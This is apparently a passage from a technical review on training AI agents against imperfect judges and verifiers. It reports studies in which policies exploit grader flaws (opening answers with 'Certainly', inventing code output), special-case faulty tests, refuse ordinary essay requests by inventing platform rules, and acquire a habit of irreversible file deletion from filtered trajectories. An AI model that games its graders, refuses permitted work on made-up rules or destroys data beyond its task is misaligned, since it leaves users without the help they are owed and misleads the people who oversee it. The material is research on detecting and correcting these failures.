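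With whole-group flips, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to a flip rate of 20%, and was 2 points below it at 30%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a noticeable loss is still possible. The best score dropped to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. The policy improved even at 50%, where $J$ is zero, because the penalty for leaving out the code block was never flipped.

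A real judge rarely reverses the ranking of an entire group. It is more likely to misjudge one attempt and get the next one right, so the individual flips are probably the better guide to how its errors affect training. These flips lower performance by 4 to 5 points at a rate of only 10%.

Plesner and colleagues also tried different rates of false positives and false negatives, but this experiment can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group, they randomly decided whether to reject everything good and, separately, whether to accept everything bad. When only one of the two happens, all the rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training, so swapping the two rates leaves the training signal unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to put precision first, but this design doesn't support it.

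Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole math questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, where $J$ is only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50% the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

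The Qwen result may also overstate how much a policy can learn from noisy rewards. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark when trained with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones by adding both kinds to an otherwise perfect grader. The task was adding and subtracting long decimal numbers. Two models trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and the table gives the share of new problems each then solved in a single try.

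| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
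| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo had not caught up after 500 steps when half of its right answers were rejected. Systematic false negatives also did little harm, because the models learned to avoid the formatting that the grader rejected. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the task, but late.

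Systematic false positives caused most of the damage. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned a reward by step 50. The rewards within a group were then equal, so learning plateaued. When the grader rewarded the word "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it and kept reasoning mostly correctly. When it rewarded "python", they began to write code and invent its output. The grader accepted all of these wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed.

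Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would get from a perfect grader. It is positive if the trigger tends to appear in correct work. They then used three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and the second in 5.9%. With the first phrase as the trigger, the model ended up repeating its prompt, and its final reward was 0.02. With the second, the model stopped using the phrase and reached a reward of 0.89, about as good as clean training.

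A trigger's starting frequency can therefore determine whether it has no effect or causes total failure. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" was unaffected by that trigger. Triggers based on answer length, which are hard to hit exactly, mostly caused a delay.

The grader's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality. When Egashira's group accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer false positives than before, but training produced a worse policy, probably because the policy learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

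How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time instead of always, training was badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit it. This fits the filtering example, in which an exploit wins only if it passes more often than good work. The grader here accepted every correct answer, so a trigger that works 80% of the time should lose eventually. (Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from the perfect grader and doesn't depend on how often the trigger works.)

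The patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But these were planted errors on arithmetic, far simpler than the mistakes a judge makes when reading a long trajectory.

### Better agreement, worse policy

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges with natural errors. Their "gold" judge, the large model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 chat responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then used GRPO to train chat models against each small judge for up to 1,200 steps. The design follows 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on training a policy too long against a learned reward.

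Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows each small judge's agreement with the gold judge before training (Krippendorff's alpha, times 100) and the outcome of training a policy against that small judge.

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Scores rise, then fall |
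| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Scores rise, then fall |
| 8 billion, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking, as above |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Scores keep rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Scores keep rising |

All of these policies got close to the top score from their own judge. Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict which policies the gold judge would also rate highly, as the two judges near 86 show. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed reward hacking and raised the peak gold score, but they didn't prevent its later decline. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

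The reasoning judges only appear to solve the problem, as the policy's outputs show. After about 1,000 steps, a Llama-3.1-8B policy answered an ordinary essay request by refusing, inventing a platform rule that banned the essay, and adding a note that the refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after they rewrote its instructions to target the strategy.

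The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, ahead of much stronger models. But it scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and policies trained from two other base models didn't reach the same level.

The small judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning probably copied its errors too, so an exploit that earned undeservedly high scores from one would also earn them from the other. A developer who checks a policy with a stronger judge from the same family could easily miss such an exploit. Reading a few dozen outputs would have revealed this one.

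### Why "good enough" and collapse can both be true

The phrase "an imperfect verifier is good enough" describes experiments in which the verifier's errors were mostly random flips, redrawn each time. A policy can't learn to cause such errors, so they slow training and perhaps lower the score by a few points. In the reports of collapse, the errors always occurred with the same feature, which a policy can learn to produce.

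Plesner's group saw signs of both outcomes. When they replaced the unit tests with a 30-billion-parameter judge that predicted test results, the policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the scores that judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results. The group did only one training run per judge, and the paper doesn't identify what the policy exploited.

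Policies don't always learn to exploit a judge's natural errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang (2026) in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, by contrast, a language-model judge sometimes accepted empty answers, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, most of them onto empty output within about 170 steps. With the same judge and the same policy, some runs collapsed and others didn't, so a single stable run is weak evidence that a judge is safe. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to find six of them and never found the other two.

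Some of the disagreement is about errors that are systematic but hard to exploit. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct answer keys with the model's own typical wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys increased, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. For agents, the equivalent would be a judge that shares the policy's misconceptions, which is plausible when both come from the same model family.

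El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a fixed budget and a KL penalty, and found that random flips alone lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. This setup explains part of the loss. The penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards its starting point, and a weaker signal counteracts it less. Longer training might therefore never close the gap, contrary to what the simple equation for $g$ suggests.

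### Selecting too hard on a learned score

*Overoptimisation* occurs when raising a learned score further stops improving true quality or makes it worse. This happened in online training with Liu's non-reasoning judges. Strict selection from a fixed set can have a similar effect, depending on how the judge's largest errors are distributed.

With the idealised judge from the earlier sections, whose errors are normally distributed, a stricter cutoff always raises the mean quality of the kept trajectories. Suppose instead that true quality is still a standard normal variable, but the judge scores 99% of trajectories perfectly and gives the other 1%, picked at random, the highest score on the scale.

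| Share kept | Mean quality, perfect judge | Mean quality, 1% misread |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.72 |
| Top 2% | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0 |

This judge is right 99% of the time. Its errors hardly matter when the filter keeps the top 10% of attempts, but when the filter keeps only the top 1%, misjudged attempts fill the whole filtered set.

Scores without an upper limit can have *heavy-tailed* errors, where very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $t^{-3}$. At $t = 5$, this is 8 in 1,000, while the chance that true quality exceeds 5 is about 3 in 10 million. Nearly every attempt that scores far above the rest therefore does so because of a large error. At a high cutoff $t$, the mean quality of the kept attempts is about $3/t$, or 0.3 at a cutoff of 10 and 0.03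 at 100.

A KL penalty gives little protection in this case. If a policy moves 1% of its probability onto attempts whose errors exceed 1,000 and average 1,500, its average score rises by about 15 while its true quality barely changes. The KL divergence from the old policy is 0.15, less than a quarter of the 0.64 for best-of-4 selection. Exponential weights fail for the same reason.

Most prompted judges use a bounded scale, which rules out an error of 1,000, but they can still give full marks to a cluster of bad attempts. None of the experiments above measured the tail of a judge's errors, so we don't know how often either pattern occurs on agent trajectories.

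If the judge's misreadings are random, strict selection can at worst bring the policy back to the average of the pool. The policy falls below that average only if the top scores favour a harmful feature. For example, if the judge gives full marks to every date-parser attempt that claims success without testing, the top 1% could consist entirely of such attempts, and the policy would learn to make the same claim.

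### What is missing for filtered agent trajectories

Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found no training studies of verifier errors in agent tasks, only audits of the graders. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Their survey covers reinforcement learning, but the experiments above leave the same gap for SFT, because none of them planted errors in a judge's scores, filtered a fixed set of agent trajectories with those scores, trained a policy on the rest and measured its behavior.

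The arithmetic of repeated filtering should roughly carry over, because it depends only on which attempts pass. The collapses are less likely to carry over, because they came after hundreds of updates in which the policy could try a trigger, earn a reward and try it more often. An agent trained once on a teacher's trajectories can't do this.

The closest evidence on SFT comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi. Six models first trained on another model's recorded solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the test program, and then went through reinforcement learning. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the recorded solutions also learned to cheat, but their performance levelled off instead. The samples are too small to show that the recorded solutions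 made cheating more likely, but the results suggest that a few false positives in an SFT dataset can harm the policy later, when it starts to train on its own attempts.

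## What else does the policy learn from the trajectories that pass?

The policy learns whatever is more common among accepted trajectories than in the whole pool, including traits that nobody scored. It learns some traits because they tend to accompany good work or because the judge scores them higher. Others come from the prompt or the teacher that produced the trajectories, and these can remain even if the filter judges every result correctly. Nearly all the experiments below use SFT on fixed data.

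### How selection spreads a trait

Let $z(\tau)$ measure a trait of a trajectory. It could be the length, or a value of 1 if the agent sounds confident and 0 if it doesn't. With $a(\tau)$ again the probability that the judge accepts the trajectory, the average of $z$ among accepted trajectories is $\mathbb{E}[za]/\mathbb{E}[a]$. Subtracting the average over the whole pool gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[z] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, a)}{\mathbb{E}[a]}$$

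A trait therefore spreads if trajectories with more of it pass more often. A strict filter makes the denominator small, so the same covariance has a larger effect. With continuous weights or bins, the weight replaces $a$. Evolutionary biologists use the same formula, as part of the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a population.

Suppose 60% of attempts at the date parser sound confident, and 50% of those pass, compared with 40% of the others. The acceptance rate is 46% and the covariance is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.024. Dividing the covariance by the acceptance rate gives a rise of about 5 percentage points, so the new policy sounds confident in 65% of its attempts. If confident attempts keep passing 1.25 times as often as the others, the share reaches 82% after five rounds, even though no one intended to train for confidence.

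These pass rates don't show why confident attempts pass more often. The judge may favour a confident tone. If 43% of attempts are good whatever their tone, the pass rates fit a judge that accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones when they sound confident, but 72% and 16% when they don't. Or the judge may ignore tone and accept 90% of all good attempts and 20% of all bad ones, while 43% of the confident attempts are good and only 29% of the others are. The first round looks the same in both cases, but later rounds differ.

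| Rounds of filtering | Confident, if the judge favours the tone | Confident, if the tone goes with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% |
| 5 | 82% | 69% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |

If a confident tone is only correlated with quality, it stops spreading once nearly all attempts are good, because it no longer affects which ones pass. It keeps spreading if the judge favours the tone itself. A developer can tell the two cases apart after one round by comparing the pass rates of confident and plain attempts that people consider equally good.

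The second case can still cause trouble. The table assumes that the policy imitates perfectly, copying the success along with the tone. In practice the tone is probably much easier to copy than the skill, so the policy may sound confident on hard tasks that it still fails.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

The formula describes changes relative to the pool of attempts, but the pool can differ from what the policy would normally produce. In the 2025 LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, users ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout tested what happens when the attempts come from a prompt that encourages cheating and the filter removes every attempt that cheats.

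The model was GPT-4o-mini, and the tasks were short Python problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so to pass them all the model had to write a special case for it, which counted as a hack. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it did so 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with a language-model judge and by hand. The hand check caught two or three that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

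Next they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers, one with the prompt that encouraged hacking and one with that prompt deleted, so that the answers appeared to follow an ordinary request. On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the prompt hacked less than before, while the model trained without it hacked significantly more, although every program in its training set was honest.

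The post reports that this caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so it may mostly have taught the model to hack when told to. Training on hacks with the prompt deleted produced the most hacking.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that precedes each answer. Take an invented example with the same 28% hacking rate. Suppose the model aims to pass the tests in 10% of its reasoning traces under a normal prompt and in 40% under the encouraging one. Half of those test-focused attempts end in a hack, as do about 13% of the others. Removing the hacks lowers the test-focused share from 40% to 28%, which is still almost three times the normal rate, because the filter removes less of this reasoning than the prompt added.

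Readers of the post objected that the training data were clean only in their final answers. In reply, the researchers had a language model check the reasoning in the retained traces. It found that 50% mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. One researcher also read ten traces at random; two looked clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven seemed innocent. In one of the suspicious traces, the model notices that a test wrongly gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considers a workaround, then writes a correct program.

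This analysis largely confirms the objection, but it doesn't undermine the main finding that perfect outcome labels don't guarantee an honest policy. It helps explain that finding, because the model trained on reasoning that treated passing the tests as a goal, without seeing any instruction that would explain that goal, and could learn to reason that way by default.

Another objection was that the judge had let some hacks through. With so few examples, the manual check makes this unlikely to explain the whole effect. The researchers had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model picked one of two given programs.

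Training other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both of which had hacked often to begin with. So honest answers can improve a model that already hacks often but make a more honest one worse. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

The experiment did not include training on the programs without the reasoning, a control that would test the explanation directly. One of the researchers guessed that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. According to the post, deleted prompts are almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

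However, pipelines sometimes delete part of the prompt. *STaR* removed the supplied answers from its training examples, and Huang's judge relied on the reference patch. In both cases, the student imitates behaviour that depended on information it won't have.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a model can learn a trait because a prompt was deleted from its training examples, a developer might be able to prevent this by adding a prompt. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to each training example. The model can fit the examples by following the instruction, without changing its default behavior. The developer removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

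*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) includes a small test with 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation. The training signal favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did under ordinary training but learned almost none of the brevity.

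How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted how much training would change that trait. If a prompt brings out more of a trait than the training signal favours, training is expected to reduce the trait, and the paper found a case of this. The cheating experiment fits the same pattern. The honest answers contained less cheating than the model would otherwise have produced under the encouraging prompt, so training with that prompt reduced cheating. The same answers contained more test-minded reasoning than the model usually produced without the prompt, so training without it increased that kind of reasoning.

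The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), found that the model still learns the trait. It used a system prompt calling the model malicious and evil while training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The trained models behaved normally under default prompts, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. Prompts that only mentioned writing insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it back to some degree.

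The technique also seems less dependable in online reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, found that inoculation gave modest protection, varied a lot between runs, and somewhat reduced performance.

Text other than reasoning can also shift a model's behaviour this way. Anthropic fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking, which changed how often the models hacked. Most of the change came in the first 64 training steps, but those steps contained about 59 million tokens, far more than 146 short solutions.

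### Traits that no reader can see

The text in the cheating experiment contained visible clues. In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model through data that have no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated their main experiment.

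In one experiment, a teacher model was told that it loved a particular animal and asked to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted lists. A student that started from the same model as the teacher was then trained on 10,000 of these lists, and a control student was trained on lists from a teacher with no such instruction. For several animals, the first student was more likely than the control to name the teacher's favourite as its own.

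The effect could be very large. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier could barely distinguish number lists written by a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50.

Ordinary language can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the training data were paraphrases of unrelated text, which two judges and a keyword filter checked for faithfulness. Two of five animal preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. No humans checked the paraphrases, so small differences in meaning may explain part of the effect.

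Transfer fails in many settings, though. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a smaller effect in a Gemma model than in Qwen, and almost none in a Ministral model. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although later work found transfer between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

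Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on the training method. It was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank (the setting that controls how many weights LoRA adds), weaker at low and high ranks, and absent when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in 0.9% when tested with a different one.

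These limits are less reassuring for agents, because developers often fine-tune agents with LoRA, as Li's group and Han did, and usually run them with the same system prompt they were trained with. The conclusion that the effect comes only from LoRA may also be too strong, because some of the original experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method behind it.

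Repeated rounds don't seem to amplify hidden traits by themselves. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed seven traits down chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The traits faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. This fits the covariance formula, since nothing in the chain selected for the trait. If a judge accepted trajectories with the trait more often, the trait could grow as confidence does in the example.

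### A deletion habit in filtered agent trajectories

The closest experiment to filtering agent trajectories is in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, by Dang, Xie and Younis (2026). They fine-tuned a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting a file or account was the right response, until it deleted things readily. The teacher then made 400 attempts at harmless tasks, such as listing directories and writing reports. A filter discarded every attempt that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean". They then trained a student model on the rest.

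They tested the student on 100 tasks where deletion was possible but not necessary, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

| Test | Measure | Untrained model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool, with nothing executed | Destructive choice first | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Up to eight turns, with tools that really run | Something irreversibly destroyed | 6.4% | 33.9% |

The second test is better evidence. Part of the increase in the first test also appeared in a control student whose teacher had learned to use reversible actions on the same 150 tasks, so that part comes from distillation in general. This general effect vanished when agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the teacher's deletion habit remained. Results also varied widely with the random seed. In the first test, the three trained students' rates of choosing destruction first ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

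This probably isn't the same effect as in the number experiments. The student here was Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning from number lists. The agent's tasks also involved files and accounts, much like those in the test. The trajectories may therefore have contained ordinary clues, such as a preference for acting quickly, that a keyword filter wouldn't detect.

A language-model auditor that read the trajectories didn't prevent the transfer either. Dang and colleagues point out that checking examples one at a time can miss a signal in the dataset as a whole, and that the filter can create such a signal. Of 400 attempts per teacher, their filter kept only 64, 127 and 245 from the three deletion-prone teachers, but at least 397 from each control teacher. The number of attempts removed was a clear sign that something was wrong with the teacher, even though each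 remaining attempt looked harmless.

### What a judge would have to score

Every program in the cheating experiment was honest, so a judge that scores only outcomes would accept every example. A judge that scores only the process can accept tidy work that fails the task, as the weak link between ClawTrack's process score and task success suggests. To catch both problems, a judge has to score the outcome and the process, with a separate minimum for each.

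Scoring the reasoning takes some care. Rejecting every trace that mentions a test would have removed half of the training set, and a good software agent should think about tests and point out when one is wrong. For the date parser, the judge would have to accept an agent that reports a faulty leap-year test and reject one that plans to pass it with a special case, even if both submit the same patch.

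Even a perfect judge of single trajectories would miss some of what the policy learns. The written reasoning may leave out what led to an action, and the deleted prompt and the teacher's habits don't appear in the record. A rise in confidence from 60% to 65% is a property of the whole set, even though every trajectory in it could be fine. Traits like these show up only when someone compares whole datasets or tests the trained policy. Dang's group found the deletion habit because they knew what they had planted and wrote 100 tasks to look for it. A developer would first have to suspect the habit.

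## How can noisy scores be corrected or made safer to train on?

The right remedy for a noisy score depends on the kind of error. Averaging several gradings reduces errors that change from one grading to the next, and a simple formula corrects for error rates that the developer has measured. Neither helps if every judge makes the same mistake on the same trajectories. Finding those mistakes requires other evidence, such as careful human labels or a test that runs the agent's code. Nearly all the training results come from online reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, so applying them to filtered agent trajectories requires some extrapolation.

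### Audit the judge first

An audit compares the judge's verdicts with careful human labels on a random sample. Suppose the judge accepts 3,000 of 10,000 trajectories. People label 100 of the accepted ones and find that 85 are good. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

so the precision is probably between 78% and 92%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 200 labels, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 1,200.

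The developer also needs labels for rejected trajectories. If 10 out of 100 rejected ones turn out to be good, the estimates for the whole dataset are:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,550 | 450 |
| Rejected | 700 | 6,300 |

The false-positive rate is then 450/6,750, or 7%, and the false-negative rate is 700/3,250, or 22%. The false-negative rate is much less certain. The share of rejected trajectories that are good could be from 5% to 17%, and because the rejected pool is large, the false-negative rate could be from 12% to 32%. A developer who needs both rates should therefore label more rejected trajectories next.

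A small sample can easily miss a rare exploit. If 1% of accepted trajectories contain one, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. It takes about 300 labeled trajectories with no exploits to be 95% confident that the share is below 1%.

The main drawback is the time people spend labelling. At 20 minutes per trajectory, 200 labels take about 67 hours. The labellers should also be able to run the code, because human readers, like judges, can believe an agent's false claim that the date parser now works.

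### Grade more than once

If $n$ gradings each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

This is what a smaller number of independent gradings would give:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With independent errors, four gradings count as four. With identical errors, they count as one.

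The idealised judge whose errors are as large as the real differences in quality gives a mean quality of 1.24 among the top 10% of trajectories when each is graded once. Averaging four gradings with independent errors raises this mean to 1.57. If half of the error variance comes from errors that repeat in every grading, four gradings raise it only to 1.38, and further gradings cannot raise it above 1.43.

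Using different models as judges should make their errors more independent, but the remaining correlation can still limit the benefit of adding judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. On 1,000 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes. Setting $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 2 and $n$ to 9 in the formula gives a correlation of 0.44, the value Kohli measured. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

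Kohli also tested the panel on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreement with the human majority. But the judges' errors were just as correlated on RewardBench, where the right answers are fixed.

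The best single judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of Kohli's four datasets and matched it on the fourth. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped. A developer with audit labels may therefore do better by using them to find the best judge than by paying for nine judges.

Newer judges are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on 400 pairs of answers.

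| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel has the most independent votes, but the three strongest judges are more accurate. (The paper's introduction says the mixed panel had the highest majority accuracy, which is true only on its second dataset.) Effective votes measure independence, not accuracy, so a panel that voted by tossing coins would get a perfect score.

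A low average correlation between judges' votes doesn't prove that their labels are safe to train on either. Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the reference labels to simulate a group of judges that make the same mistakes. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent. Yet only 79% of the pairs that passed a filter requiring 75% agreement had the right verdict. When they trained small models with DPO on data from such a filter, the remaining mistakes weakened the models' preference for the better answers, though their accuracy in picking those answers didn't clearly change.

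Requiring two judges to accept a trajectory is a simple way to lower the false-positive rate, but correlated errors make this less effective too. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of bad attempts and 90% of good ones. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of bad attempts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44 on both good and bad attempts, both accept 11%. When 30% of attempts are good, adding the second judge raises precision from 66% to 77%, compared with 90% if the errors were independent. It also doubles the grading cost and raises the share of good attempts rejected from 10% to 15%.

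### Correct for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adjust pass/fail rewards for the judge's average error rates. Their *backward correction* replaces a reward $r$ of 1 or 0 with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

where $J$ is again 1 minus both error rates. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, $J$ is 0.7. An accepted attempt gets 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. If the errors are random, the average is right for both kinds of attempt:

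$$\text{good: } 0.9 \times 1.143 + 0.1 \times (-0.286) = 1$$

$$\text{bad: } 0.2 \times 1.143 + 0.8 \times (-0.286) = 0$$

Bad attempts have an average corrected score of zero only because the rejected ones get negative scores. If the developer discards rejected attempts, a good attempt is still 4.5 times as likely as a bad one to enter the training set. Giving all accepted attempts the same new weight doesn't change that ratio, so filtered SFT can't reproduce the correction.

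A developer could use the corrected rewards as SFT weights, including the negative ones. If 300 of 1,000 attempts are good, this judge accepts 410 and rejects 590. Their total weights are 469 and −169, which sum to 300, the number of good attempts. But the correction only works on average, and a long trajectory rarely appears twice, so each rejected trajectory keeps its negative weight. The developer would have to limit the effect of these weights, as TOPR does.

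A filtering pipeline can still apply the formula to whole tasks. In the earlier three-task example, the judge accepted 235 of 1,000 attempts at the hard task. The corrected success rate is (0.235 − 0.2)/0.7 = 5%, so most of the accepted attempts are false positives. The developer can then drop the task or check its trajectories by hand. The correction requires many attempts per task, and the estimate will be wrong if the judge makes more errors on hard tasks than it did in the audit.

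The correction also makes rewards noisier, multiplying their variance by $1/J^2$, which is about 2 when $J$ is 0.7 and about 11 when $J$ is 0.3. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong error rates, overestimates hurt performance while underestimates did little harm, so rounding the rates down is safer.

In ordinary GRPO, the correction has no effect because it shifts and scales every reward in a group equally, and standardisation undoes both changes. Cai's group therefore skip the standardisation. They subtract the average corrected reward of the other attempts in the group and divide by a fixed number. The false-positive rate still cancels in the subtraction, which leaves only the factor $1/J$. If the error rates are the same for all tasks, the correction makes the reward signal stronger without changing its direction.

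A stronger signal can still matter when training includes a KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors then lower the success rate at which the policy settles. In their analysis, the final share of good attempts $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde{\sigma}}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the starting share, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $\tilde{\sigma}$ the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. With $\beta = 2$, a policy that starts at 30% settles at 54% with a perfect judge and at 46% with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying $\beta$ by 0.7 brings it back to 54%, so in this case weakening the penalty does the same job as the correction.

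El Mansouri's group estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data and applied the backward correction. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code, compared with using the same reward models uncorrected.

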